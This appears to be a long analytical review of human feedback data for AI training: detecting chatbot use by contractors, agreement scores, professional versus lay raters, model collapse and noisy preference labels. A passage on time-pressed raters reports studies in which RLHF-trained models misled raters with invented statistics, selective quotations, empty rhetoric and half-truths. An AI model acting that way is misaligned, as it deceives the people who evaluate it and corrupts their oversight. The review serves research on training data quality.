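Suppose that 1,000 people each submit one piece of work and 30% of them used a model. A detector catches 90% of those who did and wrongly flags 5% of those who didn't. It flags 270 of the 300 model users and 35 of the 700 honest workers:

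35 / (270 + 35) = 0.115

So about 11% of the people it flags are innocent. It also misses 30 model users. The proportion of innocent people rises steeply when fewer workers cheat, even though the detector is just as accurate:

| Model users among 1,000 workers | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 11% |
| 80 | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

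The second row uses the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, and the third uses the 1% of submissions that Sehgal and colleagues observed. At the 1% rate, a vendor that dismissed everyone the detector flagged would mostly dismiss honest people.

Real detectors can be much worse. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models whether survey answers were AI-generated. Four of their seven surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so almost any answer flagged in those surveys was flagged by mistake. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42% of these answers on average. The best of the four models, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrongly flagged 6% on average, with a range of 1% to 14% depending on the survey.

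GPT-3.5-Turbo also flagged 31% of the answers in the three surveys from after ChatGPT's release, and some of those flags must be errors too. If it caught every AI answer and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones, the true share of AI answers was about 26%. If it wrongly flagged 14% of the human ones, the share was about 19%. Both figures would be higher if it missed some AI answers.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei instead had models answer the survey questions in advance, then looked for people's answers that closely resembled the models' answers. At the strictest setting, this method flagged only 0.2% of the answers from 2021 and 2% of the later ones, so it probably flags few honest workers but misses most of those who used models.

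Recording people's behaviour to detect AI use has similar problems. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns researchers that home-made checks on typing speed or leaving the page wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Many journalists type fast and work from notes, so these checks could wrongly flag them.

Vendors could make fewer mistakes by judging each person on many tasks. Suppose a vendor uses the same detector on ten tasks and investigates anyone it flags at least three times. An honest worker would have about a 1% chance of being investigated, while someone who used a model for five of the ten tasks would have about a 99% chance. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence across studies in this way, because a few workers account for most of the model use. However, these figures hold only if the detector's mistakes are independent.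 If a person's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector may flag that person every time.

### Measuring agreement that a model can't explain

These text detectors don't help when the answer is a choice between A and B. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers' answers with one another instead. Its method gives a worker credit only for agreement that a chatbot's answers don't explain, because two people who copy the same chatbot agree almost perfectly.

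The developer first has a model answer the same tasks as the workers. It then sorts the tasks by the model's answer and compares workers within each group. For a task with two possible answers, a worker's expected score is:

score = Σ P(z) × [P(match on the same task | z) − P(match on different tasks | z)]

Here z is the model's answer, P(z) is the share of tasks on which the model gave that answer, and Σ adds the results for all its possible answers. The first probability in the brackets is how often the worker and a randomly chosen colleague give the same answer to the same task. The second is how often the worker's answer to one task matches the colleague's answer to another, when the model gave the same answer to both. This second probability measures how often the two would agree even if neither looked closely at the task.

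Suppose the model prefers A in half of the comparisons and B in the other half. Where it prefers A, an honest rater picks A 70% of the time, and two honest raters agree 80% of the time. If their choices on different comparisons are unrelated, they will match there with probability:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Each therefore scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. If the pattern is reversed where the model prefers B, the overall score is also 0.22.

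Suppose one rater copies the model and so always picks A in this group. An honest colleague picks A 70% of the time, so the two match on 70% of the comparisons. They would also match 70% of the time if the copier's answer on one comparison were paired with the colleague's answer on another, because the copier's answer never changes. Since the two rates are equal, the copier scores zero.

| Pair of raters | Match on the same comparison | Score that ignores the model | Score that allows for the model |
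|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One honest, one copying | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both copying | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The third column subtracts the 50% agreement expected across all comparisons, without sorting them by the model's answer. By that measure, two copiers score higher than two honest raters. The method also catches people who answer badly without using a model. Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In this example, a random chooser would score zero, and someone who always reversed their honest choice would score −0.22.

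The method depends on several assumptions:

- More than one person judges each task, and the tasks are similar enough to analyse together.
- The developer can obtain answers like those the cheats are using, ideally from the same model.
- After allowing for the model's answers, honest workers agree with one another more than copiers agree with anyone.
- Cheats copy or guess on some tasks and answer the others honestly. They do not form their own judgement and then blend it with the model's.

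Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the third assumption on real human answers and found that it generally held when the developer and the cheats used the same model, but was less reliable when they used different ones. The researchers could not confirm the stronger assumptions needed to catch people who blend their own judgement with the model's, because separate answers from the same model had more in common than those assumptions allow.

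They then tested the method on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of model answers, the kind of data used to train reward models. Two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific had judged each comparison. The researchers replaced some of these people with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The new method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. In the worst tenth of the trials, this figure was at most 77% for the new method and at most 45%, which is worse than chance, for every alternative. On three sets of judgements about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the new method was only slightly better than the best alternative.

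These results come from simulated cheats who copied a model that is now several years old. A newer model may predict honest raters' choices much more accurately, which would leave less agreement for the method to reward. If it predicted them perfectly, an honest rater and a copier would both score zero.

An unusually skilled rater could also get a low score. If an editor notices an invented fact that every other rater misses, her choice will differ from theirs, and she will get no credit for being right. A vendor that used the score to decide whom to keep would need an expert to check the low-scoring work first.

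## Experiments comparing professional writers with other raters

Trained writers and ordinary readers often prefer different texts, so a developer that lost its professional writers would get different feedback, at least on literary prose. Whether that feedback would be worse depends partly on whose taste the developer wants its model to satisfy.

A professional writer could contribute better demonstrations, finer judgement, and explanations of why one text is better than another. Researchers have studied judgement most, and have worked mainly with fiction writers and poets from American graduate programmes. Their results may not carry over to the web pages and product descriptions written by copywriters, whose paid work has shrunk most.

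### The same excerpts before two groups of readers

The largest comparison is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which tested 28 writers against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. Writers and models had the same task of writing up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, from a detailed description of the content.

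The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgements about which excerpt was better written or closer to the author's style, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers repeated the comparison with versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

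| Question | AI text | Trained writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI | Agreement among writers (κ) | Agreement among general readers (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | ordinary | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Better written | fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Closer in style | ordinary | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Closer in style | fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

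The two groups disagreed about the quality of the models' ordinary output. One preferred the AI text and the other did not, with a gap of 30 percentage points between them. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and the gap fell to 12 points.

The percentages for ordinary output are conversions from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For writing quality, the trained writers' ratio was 0.13, which sounds like eight to one in favour of human text. But the ratio compares the odds that the AI text wins with the odds that the human text wins, and each is the inverse of the other, so it equals the ordinary odds squared:

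√0.13 = 0.36

0.36 / (1 + 0.36) = 27%

The same conversion reproduces the percentages that Chakrabarty and colleagues published for the fine-tuned models.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a version with 131 lay readers. Three trained writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's preference was decided by majority vote. Trained writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of 150 pairs and lay readers in 44.0%. Majority voting exaggerates a group's leaning. If three writers each independently chose the human text 73% of the time, the majority would choose it 82% of the time. The 28 writers and their judgements appear to be the same as in the earlier experiment, since the agreement scores are identical, so this is not an independent replication.

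The trained writers may also have widened the gap by recognising and favouring work by people with the same education as themselves. Using models from 2024 may have widened it too, since newer models may produce text with fewer of the traits that the trained writers disliked.

### How much a reward model could learn from each group

The κ (kappa) in the table measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.41 means that two trained writers agreed on about 70% of pairs, a rate similar to that of the raters OpenAI chose for InstructGPT. A κ of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed on about 54%.

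This limits what a reward model can learn. Suppose a share q of the group prefers the more popular text in every pair. Two members then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which makes κ equal to (2q − 1)², and so:

q = (1 + √κ) / 2

Even a perfect reward model, which always picked the more popular text, would match an individual's choice at most 82% of the time for the trained writers and 64% for the general readers. Both limits would be lower if people disagreed more about some pairs than about others.

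A developer could compensate for general readers' lower reliability by asking more of them. A majority of nine general readers would identify their group's favourite about 81% of the time, roughly as reliably as one trained writer identifies the writers' favourite. The extra votes would improve the estimate of what general readers like, but would not move it towards the text that trained writers preferred.

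Low agreement could mean that people have different tastes or that some chose carelessly. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because random choices would not have produced a clear overall preference for AI prose. The researchers would have had to show people some pairs twice to find out how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

### Books as demonstrations

Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the models' stylistic flaws. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the excerpts from models without fine-tuning but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, trained writers disliked the texts that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was too small to distinguish from zero.

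The comparison was uneven because the human writers had read twenty excerpts by each author, while the fine-tuned models had learned from whole books. Still, it shows that skilled prose works well as a training demonstration, and that a developer may not need contractors to write it. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, and the imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more published work.

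Published books contain few demonstrations of an ideal answer to a chatbot user's question, and none written to satisfy a developer's rubric. Both sides also received the content in advance, so the experiment mostly tested style and would hardly have shown a professional's advantage in deciding what to write about.

### Training a reward model on professional edits

An editor both judges a text and shows how to improve it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) argue that editing also gives a clearer signal than a choice between two answers. Two separate answers can differ in dozens of ways, and both may be bad, while an edited paragraph differs from the original only where the editor thought something was wrong.

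They first asked eight writers to correct 200 AI-written paragraphs and label each problem in their own words. The writers used about 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven faults:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose, meaning showy and overwritten description
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one paragraph about a father and daughter at a restaurant, the writer cut the clinking chopsticks and the chef's twinkling eyes, and added that the two had been eating there since the mother died. When writers later ranked different versions of the paragraphs, they tended to put those edited by other writers first, those edited by a model second, and the originals last.

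The researchers paid writers $100 for 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. That works out to around $33 an hour, slightly more than vendors usually advertise for writing. At that rate, all 1,057 paragraphs cost only about $4,200.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs from a slightly larger version of this collection. They tested the models on five sets of human judgements, four from experts and one from LM Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. The best model's average accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 60.5% for a reward model that had scored 93% on a general test.

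| Test set | Judges | Model trained on edits | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text against AI text | experts | 99.8% | 67.7% |
| AI text before and after editing | experts | 72.6% | 41.4% |
| Long pieces | experts | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Two human texts | experts | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers | the public | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The average overstates how well the model trained on edits performs. In the first row, Pangram scored 100% just by recognising AI text, and the second row uses paragraphs from the same collection as the training data. On the other three sets, o3 averaged 70.8% and the edit-trained model averaged 66.3%.

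A second experiment provides better support. The researchers generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts and used the reward model to select the best. Nine professional writers, three per set, ranked that version against a randomly chosen edit and the original draft. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Training on about a thousand edited paragraphs was therefore enough for the reward model to select edits that professionals preferred on average.

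The last row of the table is the most important evidence on whether professionals change the training signal. A reward model trained on their edits predicted the public's choices on LM Arena no better than chance. LM Arena's users were comparing whole answers and may have voted for the more useful one, so the result doesn't show that the public likes bad prose. But a developer that replaced one kind of rater with the other would be training its model towards different preferences.

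### Judging texts without errors

Results from *WritingPreferenceBench*, a test described in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), suggest that ordinary reward models do not reliably recognize good writing and that professional writers could help improve them. The test contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poetry to advertising. Both texts in each pair are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Standard reward models ranked the better text higher in only 52.7% of pairs.

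*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used judgements from eleven professional evaluators. They trained for eight hours, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of its three evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point. This removed many of the hardest cases, yet the reward models' performance was still close to random.

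Professionals also needed a day's training and a filter before their judgements were consistent enough to use. The benchmark has no lay group for comparison, and ordinary readers with the same training might have chosen much the same texts.

### Explaining the choice

In the style experiment, trained writers and lay readers differed as much in their explanations as in their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that trained writers' explanations averaged 126 words and lay readers' averaged 79, although both groups had the same instructions. Lay readers often said that a text flowed well or was easier to follow. Trained writers more often quoted a line and explained what it did, for example how the narrator's point of view revealed a character's motives. One lay reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing long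 sentences.

Explanations of a preference could help a reward model learn what mattered in a comparison. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a large Llama model on edited pairs alone, it averaged 57.6% on their five test sets. A version trained with an explanation beside each pair averaged 70.2%. Two professional writers supplied only five sample explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in imitation, so a developer may need very few explanations from professionals.

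Researchers have also used raters' written reasons to test reward models. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), expert screenwriters judged 500 pairs of stories and justified each choice by criteria such as coherence and dramatic impact. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three raters analysed each pair of creative texts, and a model turned their comments into a checklist. The researchers then checked whether a reward model's own critique included the same points. This test would catch a reward model that picks the better story because it is longer, which an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

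*EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models on human-written critiques. Its two writing tests use judgements from Reddit and votes from LM Arena, so they can show only whether critiques help predict popular taste. A critique that gave a subtle reason most readers would not share would count for little in these tests.

### Raters who are short of time

Raters' skill may not help if they have too little time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people on Upwork to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens that would take most people 15 minutes to read. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

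The researchers compared the model's answers before and after RLHF. They used two reward models for the reading task, and a simple automatic test as the reward for a programming task, which ten students checked.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
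| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model had barely become more accurate, but it defended wrong answers more persuasively, using invented statistics and carefully chosen quotations. In one case, raters' accuracy was worse than chance.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in that paper's code. The code cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of the reading examples. The reward model did not see the passages at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

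When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model earning higher rewards while becoming less accurate. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that many companies also cut long inputs, and that real raters can't read a long document for every answer.

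The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such misleading answers, but not the finding that educated people, some of them writers and editors, approved more wrong answers when the arguments were better. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence about training. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the model used more empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths.

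By setting time targets, vendors could therefore waste much of the skill they pay for. But none of these experiments tested whether journalists, who often check facts for vendors, find more errors than other raters do. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare more and less capable raters.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater may also have no settled opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm, then rated a reworded version at 0.

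Their best-known result uses PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance in random groups of the same person's ratings

A value near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely ratings varied. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

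The appendix supports a smaller figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from either the consistent or the inconsistent half and compared their majority verdict with that of five drawn from all the raters. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) with the consistent half and for 11 with the inconsistent half. The headline figure may come from adding these to get 28 prompts, or 18.7%, in which case it combines the effects of two opposite filters.

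Even 11.3% would matter to a developer training a model to refuse harmful requests, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that divide people, so verdicts on ordinary prompts should change less often. A rater with good judgement could also score as inconsistent. Someone who rates a mild question about school records as harmless and a request for children's personal details as dangerous will have high variance within the privacy theme, while someone who rates both as dangerous will look consistent.

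Hiring raters by background would probably not make ratings more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. They did not test profession, so writers might be more consistent, at least when judging writing. A developer could check by repeating some items without telling the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 task would cost $250. They have not shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

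### Whose preferences should count

Most chatbot users are not professional writers. If they prefer clear, familiar prose, training a model to please novelists could make it worse for them. The 516 general readers preferred the AI's ordinary writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph about their own opinion and then edited an AI version. They preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said that it expressed their opinion better.

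Professional writers' tastes also vary. Pairs of trained writers disagreed on nearly a third of the ordinary excerpts, even though the writers came from similar programmes and were mostly aged 25 to 35. Older writers, journalists or writers from other countries might agree with them less. In interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon, several writers lost confidence in their judgement after learning that they had chosen AI text. One realised that she had mainly been looking for readability, the quality that lay readers valued.

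These are good reasons to let users decide matters of style, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether an answer is true, because people can like an answer that misleads them. Even the people who preferred the AI's version of their opinion may not have got what they wanted, since the same study is about how AI help distorts readers' impressions of the writer and the writer's views.

A developer could have ordinary users judge whether a library notice is clear, an editor check that it contains nothing made up, and novelists judge fiction for people who want literary prose. This would require far fewer professionals than asking them to judge everything, but the developer would need to know what each user wanted and tell raters which reader to imagine. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third, even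 when each rater applies their own meaning with perfect consistency.

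## Experiments on training with contaminated or noisy feedback

When contractors secretly submit a chatbot's demonstrations as their own, the main risk is that the trained model's answers become less varied. If they submit its judgements, the training data can reflect the chatbot's preferences instead of people's, and hiring more raters may not correct this. How often vendors' contractors do either is unknown, so researchers have trained models on data containing known amounts of generated text or wrong labels.

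### How repeated training loses rare cases

Suppose that one in every 1,000 library notices mentions step-free access. A model learns to write notices with exactly this frequency, and a developer trains a second model on 1,000 of them. The chance that none of the 1,000 mentions step-free access is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

If none of the 1,000 notices contains a rare feature, the second model has no example of it to learn from, and a third model trained only on the second model's notices can't recover it. Common features survive because 1,000 notices almost always contain them.

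Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first widely cited account of this process, which they called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They proved that, in two simple mathematical settings, all variety eventually disappears if each model learns only from the one before.

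Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training it on Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 115 to 34. They then trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Perplexity rose, fell back a little and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, according to a later review by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models became only slightly worse.

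They generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequences of words, and this probably sped up the loss. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods produce too many common cases even if the model has learned the original data perfectly.

### Keeping the human data

Many early experiments discarded the human data after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that if developers keep the human data and add each round of generated data to it, the error levels off instead of growing. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the training data, so its mistakes have less influence.

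*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded, more pessimistically, that mixing in human data does not generally prevent collapse unless the share of generated data shrinks towards zero. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows without limit, so a model that is permanently a little worse has collapsed only by the first definition.

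The experiments also differ in whether generated examples replace human ones. They do in *Strong Model Collapse*, which compares training sets of the same size. A contractor who secretly submits a chatbot's answer has the same effect, because the developer loses the human answer it paid for.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a threshold for the weight given to newly collected human data in training, above which collapse does not occur. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of rare cases will fall below a chosen level, which is more useful than knowing when those cases will vanish completely. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that less widely used languages and marginalised communities may suffer first because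 they are already poorly represented.

Total collapse is a remote prospect. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would take trillions of rounds of training in a simple model with as much data as the public internet. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also found that forgetting is slow in simple cases with many samples. Lambert writes that developers already use generated data on a large scale without catastrophic results. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

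### A few thousand demonstrations

Most of this research is about models trained from scratch on web text over many rounds. A developer that buys 5,000 demonstrations, by contrast, may face contamination only once and may still have most of the human answers. The copied answers also often come from another company's model, which may be better than the one in training.

A small dataset can still lose rare approaches in a single round. If contractors replace a random 30% of the demonstrations with chatbot text, an approach that appears in only one demonstration has a 30% chance of disappearing, while one that appears in five has about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵). The dataset is therefore likely to lose only very rare approaches, unless contractors tend to use chatbots for the same kinds of prompt.

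Ashok and May (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. They took eight datasets for checking claims or answering questions about a passage and replaced more and more of the human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total number of examples the same. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples.

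On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until generated examples made up 90% of the training data, then dropped sharply. Replacing 125 of 5,000 generated examples with human ones reliably improved performance. Ashok and May estimated that matching the benefit of 200 more human examples would typically take about 240 generated ones for a set of factual claims, but nearly 37,000 for questions about fairy tales.

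Ashok and May's results suggest that a developer might see almost no change in test scores if its contractors copied 30% of their demonstrations from a chatbot. But Ashok and May replaced examples at random, while contractors probably turn to a chatbot when a prompt is long or difficult, which would leave human answers mostly to easy prompts. The tests also had known answers, so they could not measure whether a model's writing had become duller.

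### Variety in text and opinion

Veselovsky and colleagues found that crowd workers' summaries that seemed to come from a model were much more alike than human ones. Buying from several vendors whose contractors use different chatbots might not make the text more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which different models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's answers were. It also cites a study in which generated code varied less than the code the model had learned from, especially after RLHF.

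The evidence on opinions is weaker. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers how model-written answers affect crowdsourced data, 24 of the 127 respondents mentioned greater similarity and 16 mentioned a loss of diverse human perspectives. Some described what they expected rather than what they had seen.

Contractors who copy chatbot answers could make unpopular opinions rarer in training data. If 10% of contractors hold an unpopular view and a random 30% of all contractors copy a chatbot that always gives the popular one, only 7% of the answers will express the unpopular view. A model trained on those answers might also express it less often, but none of these experiments measured that.

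### Random mistakes and copied choices

Wrong preference labels do harm differently, by shrinking or reversing the reward gap between two answers. In the library example, where 80% of people prefer notice A to notice B, the gap is log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39.

Now suppose that tired raters accidentally reverse 20% of their choices. Notice A wins when someone prefers it and records the choice correctly, or prefers B and makes a mistake:

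0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

The reward gap falls to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward. Randomly reversing labels can't change the order unless more than half of them are reversed.

Suppose instead that raters copy 40% of the labels from a chatbot, which picks A in only 30% of comparisons like this one:

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60

| Labels | Share choosing A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
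| All honest | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% reversed at random | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% copied | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% copied | 50% | 0 |
| 80% copied | 40% | −0.41 |

When raters copy more than 60% of their labels from the chatbot, the reward model learns to score B higher. If the chatbot always picked B, the threshold would be 37.5%.

A smaller reward gap between responses matters even when they are ranked correctly. Halving every gap would have the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so the model would learn less from people's preferences. A developer that noticed could compensate by reducing the penalty, but that would not fix a reversed ranking.

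### Why more raters don't correct copying

A developer can reduce random error by asking several people to judge each pair. With 20% of choices reversed, one rater picks A 68% of the time, while the majority of nine independent raters picks it 87% of the time. With enough raters, the majority would almost always pick A.

Raters who copy the same chatbot all vote the same way, so adding raters can make the majority verdict worse. In the example with 40% copying, the chatbot picks B in 70% of comparisons. In those comparisons, A gets votes only from the honest raters who prefer it, who make up 48% of the panel (60% × 80%). A very large panel would therefore choose B in 70% of comparisons, even though a single rater chosen at random would pick A 60% of the time.

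This example assumes that everyone copies the same model. Using different models would break up the block only if they made different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on a set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The questions in both studies had correct answers, so models may agree more or less than this on matters of taste.

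*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly distinguishes random errors from biases that raters share. A reward model can tolerate many random errors, but it learns biases that consistently favour one kind of answer, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove them.

Developers can correct a model's bias if they know which labels came from the model. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that compares a model's labels with human ones on the same items. Suppose a chatbot picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 comparisons. On 1,000 comparisons that people have also judged, it picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The developer subtracts this 12-point difference from 70% and estimates that people would pick the longer answer in 58% of the full set.

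This correction depends on a small set of labels that really come from people, so hidden copying undermines it. If 40% of the supposedly human labels came from the same chatbot, the longer answer would be preferred 64.8% of the time. The apparent difference between the two sets of labels would shrink to 7.2 points, and the corrected estimate would be 62.8%, nearly five points too high.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

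Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winning and losing answers in up to half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The average reward gap halved at 16% wrong labels for a reward model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. In the library example, it would halve at 22%.

Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model was still right more than 61% of the time with 30% swapped. A developer that checked only accuracy might therefore miss the problem. The reward model also relied more on length as the labels got worse.

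*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found much the same pattern in four datasets, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predictions moved towards 50:50. The retained accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the best reward model was right 70% of the time, a coin toss would keep 71% of its accuracy.

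Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing this way helped less as the number of wrong labels increased. It didn't help at all when half were wrong, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, even the worst reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as it had more to choose from, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from those scores.

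Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how noisy preferences affect a trained language model. They treated a larger model's choices as error-free, corrupted them by known amounts, and trained the language model directly on the resulting preferences, without a separate reward model. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training.

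When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points reduced the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong. Discarding the least certain comparisons limited some kinds of damage, but strengthening the penalty for drift generally did not.

These thresholds leave less room for added noise than they seem to, because preference data already contains many disputed labels. Gao and colleagues cite rates of 19% to 37% for human raters on one test, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. If 30% of labels are already wrong and raters reverse 20% of all labels at random, 38% end up wrong, which is close to the range where Gao and colleagues saw steep losses. Many of the disputed labels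 were probably mistakes, since *RLTHF* (2025) reports that reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disputed improved the model trained on the data. Some may instead reflect different tastes.

### Errors on close calls

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error, including one in which mistakes were more common when two answers were nearly equal, and found no significant difference in how much harm they did. Wu found that the harm depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, but swapping those of the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

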